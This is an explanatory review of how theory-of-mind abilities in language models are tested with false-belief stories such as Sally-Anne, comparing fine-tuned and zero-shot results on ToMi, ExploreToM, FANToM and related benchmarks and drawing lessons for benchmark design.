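# Fine-Tuned and Zero-Shot Theory-of-Mind Results in Language Models, and What They Imply for Benchmark Design

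## How theory of mind is tested in language models, and what fine-tuned and zero-shot mean

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, know or intend, and to use this to predict what they do. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested it in children with short stories in which a character misses an event and so holds a belief that is no longer true. Computer scientists have borrowed these stories to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models can already read a passage and answer a question about it.

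A model trained on one collection of stories can score close to 100% on new stories from the same collection, then do far worse when someone changes the plot or the wording. In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that scored 98.5% on a dataset named ToMi but only between 32% and 68% on three sets of restructured stories. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in newer models in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a dataset called ExploreToM raised its accuracy there from 49.5% to 96.4%, but its accuracy on a different dataset, Hi-ToM, fell from 38.5% to 32.5%. A model more than twice the size rose from 62.0% to 95.8% on ExploreToM and fell from 43.6% to 34.2% on Hi-ToM.

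Many researchers have concluded that a model's score is more meaningful in zero-shot evaluation, where the model has not been trained on the task. Zhong and colleagues instead attribute the problem with trained models' scores to the test stories, which they think a model can answer by using a trick. They report that training on cleaner stories does carry over to new ones.

### One story, four questions

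The best-known false-belief test is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) adapts the test for question-answering models, replacing the marble with a carton of milk.

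Anne and Sally are in the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. Sally did not see the move, so she still believes the milk is in the fridge. A question about her belief is therefore a false-belief question. In the true-belief version, Sally stays and watches Anne move the milk.

In a third version, Anne also leaves after moving the milk, and Sally comes back. Containers in this dataset are treated as transparent, so Sally sees that the milk is in the pantry. Anne does not know that Sally has seen it, so she wrongly believes that Sally still thinks the milk is in its original place.

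| Question | Sally stays (true belief) | Sally leaves (false belief) | Sally leaves and returns unseen (second-order false belief) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: where was the milk at first? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: where is the milk now? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: where will Sally look? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order: where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

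The order of a belief question is the number of nested beliefs it asks about. Sally's belief about the milk is first-order, and Anne's belief about Sally's belief is second-order. Most three-year-olds fail first-order false-belief questions by naming the object's real location. Most children answer them correctly by about five, and the psychologists Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer found that six- and seven-year-olds could also answer second-order questions.

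The memory and reality questions are controls. A child who answers "fridge" may have worked out what Sally believes or may have missed the move, and asking where the milk is now helps to tell the two apart. The table also shows why a single average can mislead. A program that always names the milk's present location gets half of the six belief questions right, and only its false-belief answers show that it isn't tracking beliefs.

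### Training, prompting and shortcuts

Developers first build a language model by training it to predict text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning is anything they do afterwards to adapt it to a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example questions with correct answers and adjust its weights until it reproduces those answers. For theory of mind, the examples would be thousands of stories like the one about the milk, each with a question ("Where will Sally look?") and its answer ("fridge").

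In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model generates its own answer instead of copying a supplied one, often after written reasoning, and earns a reward when the final answer is correct. Zhong and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one for laying out the reasoning and answer in the required format. A model that wrote "Sally left before the move, so fridge" would earn both points, but so would one that wrote muddled reasoning and ended on "fridge", because neither point depends on the quality of the reasoning.

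Neither zero-shot nor few-shot evaluation changes the model's weights. In zero-shot evaluation, the model gets the milk story and the question, with no training on that dataset and no solved examples in the prompt. Few-shot evaluation puts a handful of solved stories in the prompt first. People often conflate the two, which matters for the history below.

Test stories are in-domain when they are made the same way as the training stories. A story that only replaces the milk with a hat and Sally with Emma is still in-domain. Test stories are out-of-domain when their structure, wording, format or source differs. For example, a third person might move the milk again, or the story might be told as a conversation between Anne and a neighbour.

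Overfitting happens when a model learns the particulars of its training data so closely that it fails on anything else. For example, it might handle "Sally exited the kitchen" but go wrong on "Sally slipped out for some air". A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on a dataset without the ability the dataset is meant to test, such as "if the word *exited* appears, give the first location". Zero-shot testing prevents overfitting to the dataset but only partly prevents shortcuts, because a model can use a shortcut in the data without having been trained on that data.

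### Early datasets and the networks trained on them

The first work of this kind involved a good deal of training and no large language models. Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017), in *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, used a memory network, a small system that stores each sentence of a story as a list of numbers (a vector). Given a question with vector *u*, the network assigns each stored sentence *m*ᵢ a weight

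*p*ᵢ = exp(*u* · *m*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*u* · *m*ⱼ),

so that sentences resembling the question count for more. It then combines the sentences in those proportions and produces a one-word answer. Nothing in the formula records who was in the room.

Grant and colleagues varied the training stories and kept the test the same. In one condition, the training stories stated the belief outright (Sally believes the milk is in the pantry) and asked where Sally searched. The test stories described only actions, so the network had to infer the belief. The network passed the false-belief test and failed the true-belief one, the reverse of what a three-year-old would do. It had apparently learned to find the sentence that contained both Sally and a container. In the false-belief story, that sentence is "Sally placed the milk in the pantry", and the pantry is the right answer. In the true-belief story, the same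 sentence gives the wrong answer because Sally has since watched Anne move the milk.

Even after training on stories of the same form as the test, with an even mix of true and false beliefs, the network had a median accuracy of only about 55% on both tests. Grant and colleagues concluded that it was memorising how to answer particular questions. They then built a version with a separate memory for each character, which came close to a perfect score after training on the widest mix of stories. But its input also specified which character observed which sentence, and working that out is a large part of the problem in a false-belief story.

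The milk stories followed a year later, in a dataset that later researchers call ToM-bAbI (bAbI was an earlier set of toy reasoning tasks). Nematzadeh and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples from templates, pairing each of the three versions of the story with each of the four questions, and trained four kinds of network on them. The best run of each network reached 100% on single-episode stories. On stories with several episodes, accuracy ranged from 82% to 94%, below their 95% threshold for success.

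Two further checks suggest that even those figures overstate the networks' ability to reason about beliefs. In the first, Nematzadeh and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences into the test stories, with a 10% chance of one before each sentence. All four networks lost accuracy, and the one that had done best, at 94.3%, fell to 76.8% and finished last. The second check shrank the simplest network's memory from 50 sentences to 10, and its accuracy on the first-order false-belief question rose from 5.1% to 97.5%. The shorter memory excluded most of the other episodes, which made the hard dataset more like the easy one, so the gain did not come from better reasoning about Sally. Nematzadeh and colleagues warned that success on such toy tasks is not enough to establish reasoning.

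Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, examined which sentences the simplest network weighted most heavily, and found that the networks were probably relying on the word "exited". Nobody exits in the true-belief version, and somebody exits in the other two. As the bottom row of the table shows, the answer to the second-order question is "pantry" when nobody leaves and "fridge" when somebody does, so a network can answer correctly by detecting that one word. This doesn't work for the first-order question, because the two versions with an exit have different answers. The network failed that question, although people find it easier than the second-order one. To test this explanation, Burns and colleagues deliberately changed the answer key, giving the false-belief story the wrong first-order answer so that it matched the other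 version with an exit. Networks trained on the altered key matched it on every first-order question.

In 2019, Le, Boureau and Nickel argued in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* that stories this formulaic make a flawed test, especially for a model trained on them. They replaced them with ToMi, whose stories also come from templates but are much less regular. The program that generates them picks two characters, a room, an object and two containers, and randomly assigns the characters to the roles of Sally and Anne. In the simplest stories, Anne moves the object and Sally leaves the room, in random order. In longer ones, Sally also comes back, either to the same room or to a different one, and Anne may leave first. A third character may enter and leave. Up to two irrelevant remarks, such as "Noah hates the pumpkin", are inserted at random points. The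 program tracks what each character believes and discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers of the three types.

This removes the "exited" shortcut. Sally leaves in every ToMi story, so the word alone no longer separates true beliefs from false ones, and a model has to track whether she left before or after the move. The stories still vary little, though. Sclar and colleagues count only six types of sentence in ToMi, each with set phrasing. Ignoring names, distractors and who enters first, the generating program can produce only twelve sequences of events. A model trained on thousands of these stories will see each sequence many times.

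### From training to prompting

By 2022 researchers could test a model on ToMi without first training it on ToMi, because GPT-3 could attempt questions it had never trained on. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested three sizes of GPT-3 on 1,861 ToMi questions, after removing items with a faulty answer key. Each question had two possible answers, and they counted the one the model rated more probable as its answer. The largest model got 90% to 100% of the factual questions right, but 55% to 60% of the questions about what a character believed, where guessing would give 50%.

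The main experiments put between 2 and 24 solved examples in the prompt, so this was not strictly a zero-shot result, although later writers often cite it as one. Using more than four examples made little difference to overall accuracy. The pattern of errors suggested that, with a few examples, GPT-3 tended to choose whichever location the story had mentioned last, a shortcut it used without having been fine-tuned on ToMi. An appendix from March 2023 gave zero-shot results on a random sample of 400 examples. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 60% on the belief questions and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 59%.

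Sap and colleagues acknowledged that a model with enough ToMi examples in its prompt could in theory work out how the program that generates the test items operates. They replied that this would undermine a claim that GPT-3 had theory of mind, but they were claiming the opposite, and failing even with a shortcut available is stronger evidence for their claim. The reply is sound, but it applies only to low scores. Once models began to do well, researchers had to worry about this shortcut again, and also about contamination, which means that test items or close copies of them were in the training data. Sap and colleagues themselves raised the concern about contamination when GPT-4 did much better on SocialIQA, a separate test of everyday social judgement.

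Zero-shot scores also depend on the prompt. In *TIMETOM*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on ToMi without any additional training. It answered 25.5% of the false-belief questions correctly, well below chance, and 74.25% when prompted to reason step by step before answering.

Those figures are now out of date. In an experiment from the *2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), researchers asked models how likely a character with a false belief was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, at every level of reasoning effort. The older GPT-4o assigned it between 43% and about 77%, depending on the version of the story. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), the strongest models now often pass short Sally-Anne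 stories but still do worse than people on tests with longer plots, more characters or video. However, the studies it cites for that gap date from 2024 and 2025.

Zero-shot testing is now common practice. In the benchmark *CogToM* (2026), every model gets a plain zero-shot prompt and answers each question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time to cancel out any preference for, say, option A. In *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, Soubki and Rambow (2025) identify a drawback: as zero-shot scores took priority, fewer studies reported how models score after training on the dataset. They regard those scores as a useful check on the dataset itself. If a small, simple model can reach a near-perfect score after training, the stories may be easier than they look, or may contain a pattern that a large model could exploit without training.

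## The 2023 experiment behind the claim

Researchers who distrust the scores of trained models often cite a 2023 experiment by Sclar and colleagues, who ran it mainly to introduce SymbolicToM. This program tracks what each character in a story believes, then gives a language model a simpler question to answer. For comparison, Sclar and colleagues trained two models on ToMi, and they altered the ToMi stories to see which approach could handle the changes. The experiment therefore mainly compares trained models with SymbolicToM. Some later papers cite it as evidence of how trained models compare with untrained models that don't use SymbolicToM, but it offers much weaker evidence on that question.

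### Two models trained on ToMi

Sclar and colleagues first corrected some wrong answers to second-order questions in the dataset and added sentences stating which room each container was in, because the original stories often left this unclear. They then trained two very different models on the corrected dataset.

The smaller one was a memory network from Arodi and Cheung's *Textual Time Travel* (2021). It saves a copy of its memory after every sentence. When asked where Sally will look for the milk, the network estimates when she was last in the room with it and answers from the memory saved at that point. Its designers had built in part of the reasoning that a false-belief test is meant to measure. The network scored 92.3% on ToMi with only 87,147 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas a large language model has billions.

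The other was Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, which has no built-in rules about beliefs. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned it for one pass over 6,000 ToMi examples, and it scored 98.5%. Both figures are averages over six types of question: memory, reality, and first- and second-order true and false beliefs. Fine-tuned Curie scored at least 95% on every type, while Textual Time Travel scored 100% on first-order false beliefs but only 82% on second-order true beliefs.

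### New plots and new wording

For the altered stories, Sclar and colleagues built three new plots from sentence types already in ToMi. They labelled the resulting test sets D1, D2 and D3.

In D1, two characters go through two false-belief episodes, one after the other, in different rooms and with different objects. Each character leaves early in one episode and moves the object in the other. Each episode has two questions, and all four are second-order.

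D2 has three characters and three containers. With the names from the milk story and a third character, Noah, it goes like this. Anne, Sally and Noah are in the kitchen, and the milk is in the fridge. Sally leaves. Anne moves the milk to the pantry while Noah is still there, and then she leaves too. Noah, now alone, moves the milk to the cupboard and leaves. The test asks every possible second-order question:

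| Where does... | Answer |
|---|---|
| Anne think Sally will look? | fridge |
| Noah think Sally will look? | fridge |
| Sally think Anne will look? | fridge |
| Sally think Noah will look? | fridge |
| Anne think Noah will look? | pantry |
| Noah think Anne will look? | pantry |

The milk is really in the cupboard, which is never the right answer.

D3 has two characters and four containers. Anne moves the milk from the first container to the second, Sally enters, and Anne leaves. Sally then moves the milk to the third container and then to the fourth. This set has first-order and second-order questions.

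Fine-tuned Curie scored 51% on D1, 68% on D2 and 32% on D3. Textual Time Travel scored 49%, 65% and 78%. It did much better than Curie on D3, perhaps because going back to the moment when a character left the room gives the right answer there.

Sclar and colleagues ran these tests only once, after they had finished developing SymbolicToM, so they could not have tuned it to the tests. Each set contains 100 stories that share one plot and differ only in names, objects and places. A single consistent mistake can therefore lower the score substantially. For example, a model that always gets one of the four D1 questions wrong loses 25 points.

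Another test set, ParaphrasedToMi, keeps the original plots and changes the wording. Sclar and colleagues had a larger version of GPT-3 suggest alternatives for each of ToMi's stock sentences, and removed the bad ones by hand. That left 21 ways to describe entering a room, 19 for leaving one and 18 for moving an object. For example, Sally might sidle into the kitchen, and the fridge might be "safeguarding" the milk.

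Textual Time Travel's average over all questions fell 54 points, to about 38%. Unfamiliar vocabulary may explain much of the drop. The network learns word meanings only from its training stories, so it would not have learned what "sidled" meant. Arodi and Cheung had already found that it was sensitive to wording. When they asked "What is the location of spinach?", it seemed to give the location of a character named Ella, but when they asked "Where is the spinach?", it named the right container.

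On the paraphrases, fine-tuned Curie's accuracy on false-belief questions fell from nearly 100% to about 60%, while its accuracy on other kinds of question held up. Its pretraining text had included words like "sidled", but one possible explanation is that it sometimes failed to recognize an unusual exit, such as "Sally flew from the kitchen". A model that treats Sally as still in the room will name the milk's new location, which is correct only if she stayed. The models that had not been fine-tuned also lost considerable accuracy on the paraphrases, so trouble with new wording was not limited to the fine-tuned ones.

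### How SymbolicToM works

SymbolicToM stores beliefs as graphs of links between people, objects and places, such as "the milk is in the fridge". One graph records the true state of the world. Each character also has one graph for their own beliefs and one for what they think each other character believes. With Anne, Sally and Noah, that makes nine belief graphs.

The program reads the story one sentence at a time. When it comes to "Anne moved the milk to the pantry", it does the following:

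1. It looks for links in the true-world graph that the new sentence contradicts, using an existing model that detects contradictions. Here it marks "the milk is in the fridge".
2. It asks a language model what the result of the action is, gets "the milk is in the pantry", and adds that as a link.
3. It finds the witnesses, meaning every character whom the graph connects to the new link. Anne and Noah are in the kitchen with the milk, so they count. Sally has left, so she doesn't.
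4. It deletes the outdated link and makes the same change in every belief graph that involves only witnesses. Those are Anne's beliefs, Noah's beliefs, and what each thinks the other believes. The five graphs that involve Sally stay as they were.

A character who walks into a room also learns what is visible there, so the program copies that information into the relevant graphs.

To answer "Where does Anne think Noah will look for the milk?", the program picks out the two names and opens the graph of what Anne thinks Noah believes. It collects the story sentences used to build that graph and passes them to a language model that hasn't been fine-tuned, with the question "Where is the milk?" Those sentences don't include Noah later moving the milk to the cupboard, because Anne didn't see it. The model should therefore output "pantry" without having to track anyone's beliefs.

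SymbolicToM improved the scores of nine models, none of them fine-tuned, on all three sets of altered stories, with one exception. Google's Flan-T5-XL fell from 86% to 76% on D1. With SymbolicToM, GPT-4 scored 100% on all three sets, and Curie scored 84%, 81% and 73%.

These are large gains, but the tests suited the method. SymbolicToM assumes that anyone in a place sees everything that happens there, and both ToMi and the altered stories follow that rule. Sclar and colleagues point out that the assumption fails in realistic settings, since a person "in the USA" does not see everything that happens there. The method also needs stories told in chronological order. It made more mistakes on the paraphrases, where it was harder to work out which links to add and remove.

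Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, add that the graphs can lose history. A graph that holds only Sally's latest belief can't show everywhere she has thought the milk was. They also say that memory use grows exponentially with the order of the question, so three characters need nine graphs for second-order questions and 27 for third-order ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, group SymbolicToM with methods that mostly depend on domain-specific designs.

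Researchers still use the idea as a point of comparison. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) replaces the graph-building program with two prompts. The model first writes a record of who believes what, then answers from it.

### Trained and untrained models on the same stories

Sclar and colleagues also tested the untrained models without SymbolicToM, and those scores are the most relevant to the case for zero-shot testing. The table shows a selection of them as percentages. The third-order questions use the D2 stories and have the form "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks that Anne will search for the milk?"

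| Model | ToMi, all six kinds | ToMi, second-order false belief | D1 | D2 | D3 | Third-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie, untrained | 47 | 26 | 37 | 39 | 57 | 28 |
| Curie, fine-tuned on ToMi | 98.5 | 100 | 51 | 68 | 32 | 76 |
| Curie, untrained, with SymbolicToM | 80 | 89 | 84 | 81 | 73 | 89 |
| Textual Time Travel, trained on ToMi | 92 | 88 | 49 | 65 | 78 | 52 |
| Flan-T5-XL, untrained | 73 | 56 | 86 | 51 | 68 | 32 |
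| GPT-3.5, untrained | 56 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 48 | 8 |
| GPT-4, untrained | 76 | 64 | 58 | 62 | 97 | 26 |

Curie is the only model that appears both with and without training on ToMi, so it allows the most direct comparison. Fine-tuning raised its score by 14 points on D1, 29 on D2 and 48 on the third-order questions, but lowered it by 25 on D3.

The larger models, which had not been fine-tuned for the task, did not clearly beat fine-tuned Curie either. Of the nine, three scored higher on D1 and seven on D3. None scored higher on D2 or on the third-order questions, although GPT-4 was far more capable in general.

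Sclar and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 scored 1% and 0% because it refused to answer, with replies such as "There is no information in the given text". *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such replies as conservative errors. They are still failures, since the stories contain the answer, but they don't show which container the model would have chosen if it had to pick one. They also make SymbolicToM's gain of 99 points on both sets hard to interpret, because part of the program's effect was to get the model to answer at all.

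The format of the question can make a large difference here. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave models the two possible containers to choose between. GPT-3.5 answered 67% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly in this format, compared with 66% of the first-order ones and 9% of the second-order ones in the open-ended version. GPT-4 did worse with the options, scoring 25.5%, compared with 73% and 64% in the open-ended version. The two teams' prompts differed in other ways too, so the answer options may not account for the whole gap.

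### Three meanings of "robust"

The models without fine-tuning were more robust if robustness means losing little accuracy when the stories change, but other definitions could lead to a different conclusion. D1 and D2 contain only second-order questions whose answer differs from the object's real location, so the fairest comparison is with ToMi's second-order false-belief questions. Fine-tuned Curie fell from 100% on those questions to 51% on D1 and 68% on D2. GPT-4 fell from 64% to 58% and 62%, while Curie without fine-tuning rose from 26% to 37% and 39%.

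Measured against its overall ToMi average of 47%, untrained Curie's 37% on D1 would look like a loss of ten points instead of a gain of eleven. The average is higher because it includes memory and reality questions, which Curie scored much higher on and which the altered sets leave out. The choice of baseline hardly matters for fine-tuned Curie, since it did well on every kind of question. D3 mixes first-order and second-order questions, so neither ToMi column matches it exactly.

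A small drop in score means little if the model scored low to begin with. A program that picked a container at random would do equally badly before and after the change, so it would count as perfectly robust by this measure.

Someone choosing a model would care more about how many of the altered stories it gets right. By that measure of robustness, fine-tuned Curie did better than Curie without fine-tuning on D1, D2 and the third-order questions, but worse on D3.

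Fine-tuned Curie scored within about a point of a rule that always names the first container in the story, so its scores don't show that fine-tuning made it better at reasoning about beliefs. On D2, the rule would answer "fridge" every time and get four of the six questions right, or 67%, while Curie scored 68%. The rule would score 50% on D1 and 75% on the third-order questions, where Curie scored 51% and 76%. The rule would also work on ToMi's second-order false-belief questions, so Curie could have learned something like it in training.

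The match could be a coincidence, because Sclar and colleagues did not break the altered-story scores down by question. A model could also get about 51% on D1 by guessing between the two containers that held the object. And the rule can't explain Curie's 32% on D3, where the first container is never correct. But the possibility weakens both readings of the table, because the higher scores may reflect a shortcut that happened to work on the new plots, and the scores on D3 may have collapsed because it didn't work there.

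Sclar and colleagues emphasise the third meaning of "robust". They found that language models kept high scores on the altered stories when SymbolicToM tracked the characters' beliefs for them. Curie with SymbolicToM beat fine-tuned Curie on all three sets and on the third-order questions. Skipping fine-tuning does not explain this result, since Curie did far worse with neither fine-tuning nor SymbolicToM. GPT-4 answered 26% of the third-order questions correctly by itself and 100% with SymbolicToM.

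Later scores on ParaphrasedToMi are also evidence against treating zero-shot models as robust in general. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 600 ParaphrasedToMi questions, with no training on the dataset. GPT-4o answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions correctly and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, had the opposite problem, scoring 97% on false beliefs and 49% on true ones at its highest effort setting. A smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 99.5% and 28.5%.

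Those reasoning models had largely solved the part of the test that people consider hard but did badly on the part that should be easy. Kim and colleagues suggest studying whether reinforcement learning influences this trade-off. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reprints their scores.

### From one experiment to a general claim

Sclar and colleagues argued against supervised training as the way forward and called for methods that combine language models with symbolic programs like theirs. They opposed training partly because of the altered-story results and partly because natural training data is scarce, since people seldom spell out who believes what when they write stories.

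A few months later, Wilf and colleagues stated the result more broadly when they cited it. They wrote that trained models are brittle and overfit in ways that do not carry over to new theory-of-mind tasks, "suggesting that zero-shot methods may be more robust". They added that zero-shot methods and evaluation were becoming common for this reason, and they used the zero-shot setting themselves.

If "zero-shot methods" includes SymbolicToM, which does no training on ToMi, the sentence is fair and suitably cautious. Wilf and colleagues were introducing a similar method, SimToM, which first asks the model which events a character knows about and then asks the question using only those events. It raised GPT-4's score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 25.5% to 87.75%. But if "zero-shot methods" means giving an untrained model the story and the question, which is how most benchmarks now use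 the term, the 2023 data don't support the sentence. Such models' scores fell less but were not consistently higher.

Some later work also drops the caution. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark that uses conversations between role-playing language models, cites Sclar and colleagues for the unqualified claim that fine-tuning "fails to generalize to out-of-domain" data. Two models, each trained on a single dataset with very little variety, are weak support for such a general claim. Sclar and colleagues did not test whether training on more varied stories would have produced the same failures.

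Their data do show that a near-perfect score on ToMi, after training on ToMi, is poor evidence of theory of mind. Fine-tuned Curie had seen every kind of sentence in D3 during training, but still got two thirds of the questions wrong when the events came in a new order. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that researchers mostly test fine-tuned models on examples very similar to the training data, and recommends testing on different data. That recommendation fits this evidence better than a general preference for zero-shot testing does.

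That advice leaves open whether better training stories could produce an ability that does transfer. Sclar later led a 2025 study that Kim and colleagues cite for using search to generate theory-of-mind training data.

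## Supervised fine-tuning on later datasets: what transferred and what did not

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, December 2024) is the main evidence that better training stories can help. A model trained on its varied computer-generated stories improved from 68% to 95% on ToMi. Teams that trained models on other datasets got results ranging from large gains to large losses.

Much of that spread comes from how much the test items differed from the training items. The closest tests use new stories of the same kind, perhaps on a new topic. More distant tests use new plots or more deeply nested beliefs, followed by tests in a new format, such as a conversation instead of a story. The most distant tests cover another kind of mental state, such as feelings instead of beliefs. The fairest measure of transfer is how much a model's score on a test changes after training.

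### New stories of the same kind

In ToMATO's conversations, each role-playing model writes a private thought before it speaks. Those thoughts supply the answers to questions about what the characters believe, want, intend, feel and know. The scenarios come from eight sources, including collections of bargaining and persuasion dialogues.

*ToMATO* describes training Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on 7,000 questions from four of these sources. Its score rose from 50.3% to 74.6% on new scenarios from the same four sources, and from 44.8% to 67.9% on scenarios from the other four. The two gains are nearly equal, so the model had not overfitted to its sources. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that fine-tuning fails to generalize out-of-domain, although the new sources changed little besides what the characters talked about. Some of the gain could also come from a difference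 in how the model was tested before and after training. The untrained model saw the four answer options in its prompt, but the trained model did not, and its answer was whichever option it rated most probable.

FANToM consists of small talk in which people come and go, missing what others say while they are away. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) built it for testing, but they also trained two models on some of its topics and tested them on the rest. When choosing which of two statements described an absent character's belief, one of these models, Flan-T5-XL, improved from 30.5% to 93.4%, close to the human score of 93.8%.

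Each piece of information in FANToM has several linked questions, and someone who has followed who heard what should get all of them right. People did so 87.5% of the time and the fine-tuned model 53.7%. The model's score fell to 26.5% when the set included a free-response question. Fine-tuning still helped greatly, since the model had scored 0.1% before it. The best model without fine-tuning, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, scored 26.6% on the version without the free-response question. The human figure comes from only 32 sets of questions.

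The other model was Curie, as in the 2023 experiment, and it got no complete set right even after training. It scored 92 out of 100 on yes/no questions about whether a given character knew a fact, but when asked to list everyone who knew the fact, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time. This gap is too large to be explained by the rule that a list must be perfect to count. With about four characters per fact, a model that made independent errors at Curie's yes/no rate would get roughly 70% of the lists right. Curie seems to have learned to answer the yes/no questions without learning anything it could use to produce the lists.

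Training helped least on real speech. *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues, 2024) introduced Common-ToM, a dataset made from four recorded phone calls. Its yes/no questions, such as whether A believes that B believes that B has stopped smoking, go up to third order. Mistral-7B scored 64.0% after training on three of the calls and testing on the fourth, compared with 60.6% for an instruction-tuned version without this training. Two graduate students scored 80% on a sample of sixty questions.

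Training improved the model's consistency much more than that gain of three points suggests. The untrained model got every question about a proposition right for 20% of propositions, and the trained model did so for 61%. Soubki and colleagues concluded that the untrained model worked very differently from people, even when its answers were correct. They had too few human answers to measure human consistency themselves, but they pointed out that people were consistent more than 80% of the time on FANToM, and by this measure training made the model more like a person.

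There is a less flattering explanation. If each proposition has about the same number of questions, the 61% that the model got entirely right account for nearly all of its 64% accuracy. It must then have been wrong on about nine in ten of the remaining questions, which is far worse than guessing. A model might come close to this pattern by ignoring the nesting and giving the same answer whether the question is about A's belief or about A's belief about B's belief. Two other results fit this explanation:

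- The correlation between a model's accuracy on first- and third-order questions about the same proposition rose from 0.20 to 0.93 with training.
- The trained model did almost equally well at every order (64.8%, 63.9% and 63.2%), while people found the deeper questions harder (85%, 80% and 75%).

Trained models lost some accuracy when the wording or setting changed, but they kept most of their gains. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 questions, 1,200 of them from ExploreToM, the dataset that Sclar's team generated. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 59% to 96% on plain ExploreToM stories, and from 45% to 78% on versions that a language model had rewritten as natural prose.

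Zhong and colleagues trained a similar model on videos and descriptions of people in an apartment. The trained model scored 74% in the apartment setting and about 67% in five new settings, including outer space and a medieval castle. Without this training, the model averaged 48% in the new settings.

### New plots and more deeply nested beliefs

ExploreToM's stories come from a program that tracks every character's beliefs and searches for plots that language models get wrong. Characters enter and leave rooms and move objects, as in ToMi, and they also salt apples, talk privately and make announcements. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions about these stories to produce ExploreToM-8B. Some of the stories were bare lists of events, and others were rewritten as natural prose.

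The model gained 27 points on ToMi and went from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, another dataset about moved objects. It also kept a high score on ExploreToM stories with more people and events than any in its training set.

In a separate experiment, Sclar and colleagues tested which stories caused the improvement on ToMi. They trained five models on 85,000 examples each and varied the share of stories that needed theory of mind from none to all, in steps of 25%. A story counted as needing theory of mind if the answer to at least one of its questions depended on whose mind the question was about. A high share of these stories was crucial for doing well on ToMi, even though a model could still answer many of the individual questions by tracking the facts.

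Such stories are uncommon unless someone looks for them. When Sclar and colleagues generated random plots from ToMi's three actions (entering, leaving and moving an object), only 13% to 32% of the stories were of this kind, depending on the number of people and moves. The right answer differed from reality for 5% to 9% of the questions. A model trained on random plots could therefore score above 90% by ignoring beliefs and always reporting the facts.

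ToMi's source and wording are new to ExploreToM-8B, because a different program generated it, but its plots mostly are not. ExploreToM includes all three of ToMi's actions, and both datasets ask where someone will search for an object. Sclar and colleagues call their stories "a conceptual superset of prior work". During training, the model had probably seen the equivalent of most ToMi plots with other names and objects. Its 95% on ToMi shows that it could apply what it had learned to another program's stories, which fine-tuned Curie often failed to do in 2023, but is little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar situations.

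Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that ToMi differs little from stories like these. Most of their training questions came from the program that generates Hi-ToM. After training, the 7B model rose from 54.7% to 80.9% on ToMi, and a model one fourteenth its size rose from 29.4% to 77.8%. If ToMi required reasoning that the training stories didn't teach, the larger model would probably have had a bigger advantage. Lu and colleagues suspect that models can do well on these datasets by learning rules that fit the structure of the stories.

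Hi-ToM is more plausibly out-of-domain for ExploreToM-8B, because it nests up to four beliefs and ExploreToM nests at most two. The overall score of 59% doesn't show how much of the gain came from questions with more than two nested beliefs.

Other experiments tested deeper nesting directly by leaving deeper questions out of training. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on first-order questions from OpenToM, a set of longer stories whose characters have personalities and preferences. The model scored 93% on first-order questions, and its second-order score rose 20 points to 65%. In the same experiment on ToMATO, it scored 88% on first-order questions, and its second-order score also rose 20 points, to 82%.

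Lu and colleagues trained a 7B model on questions up to third order, and its score on fourth-order questions rose from 29% to 94%. The fourth-order questions came from the Hi-ToM program, however. Zhong and colleagues found a simple rule that answers 99% of Hi-ToM's third- and fourth-order questions without reasoning about nested beliefs, so the model may have learned that rule.

### New formats and other mental states

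ExploreToM-8B gained much less on tests that looked less like its training stories. Its score rose from 75% to 81% on BigToM, a set of short stories written with the help of a language model. On OpenToM, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

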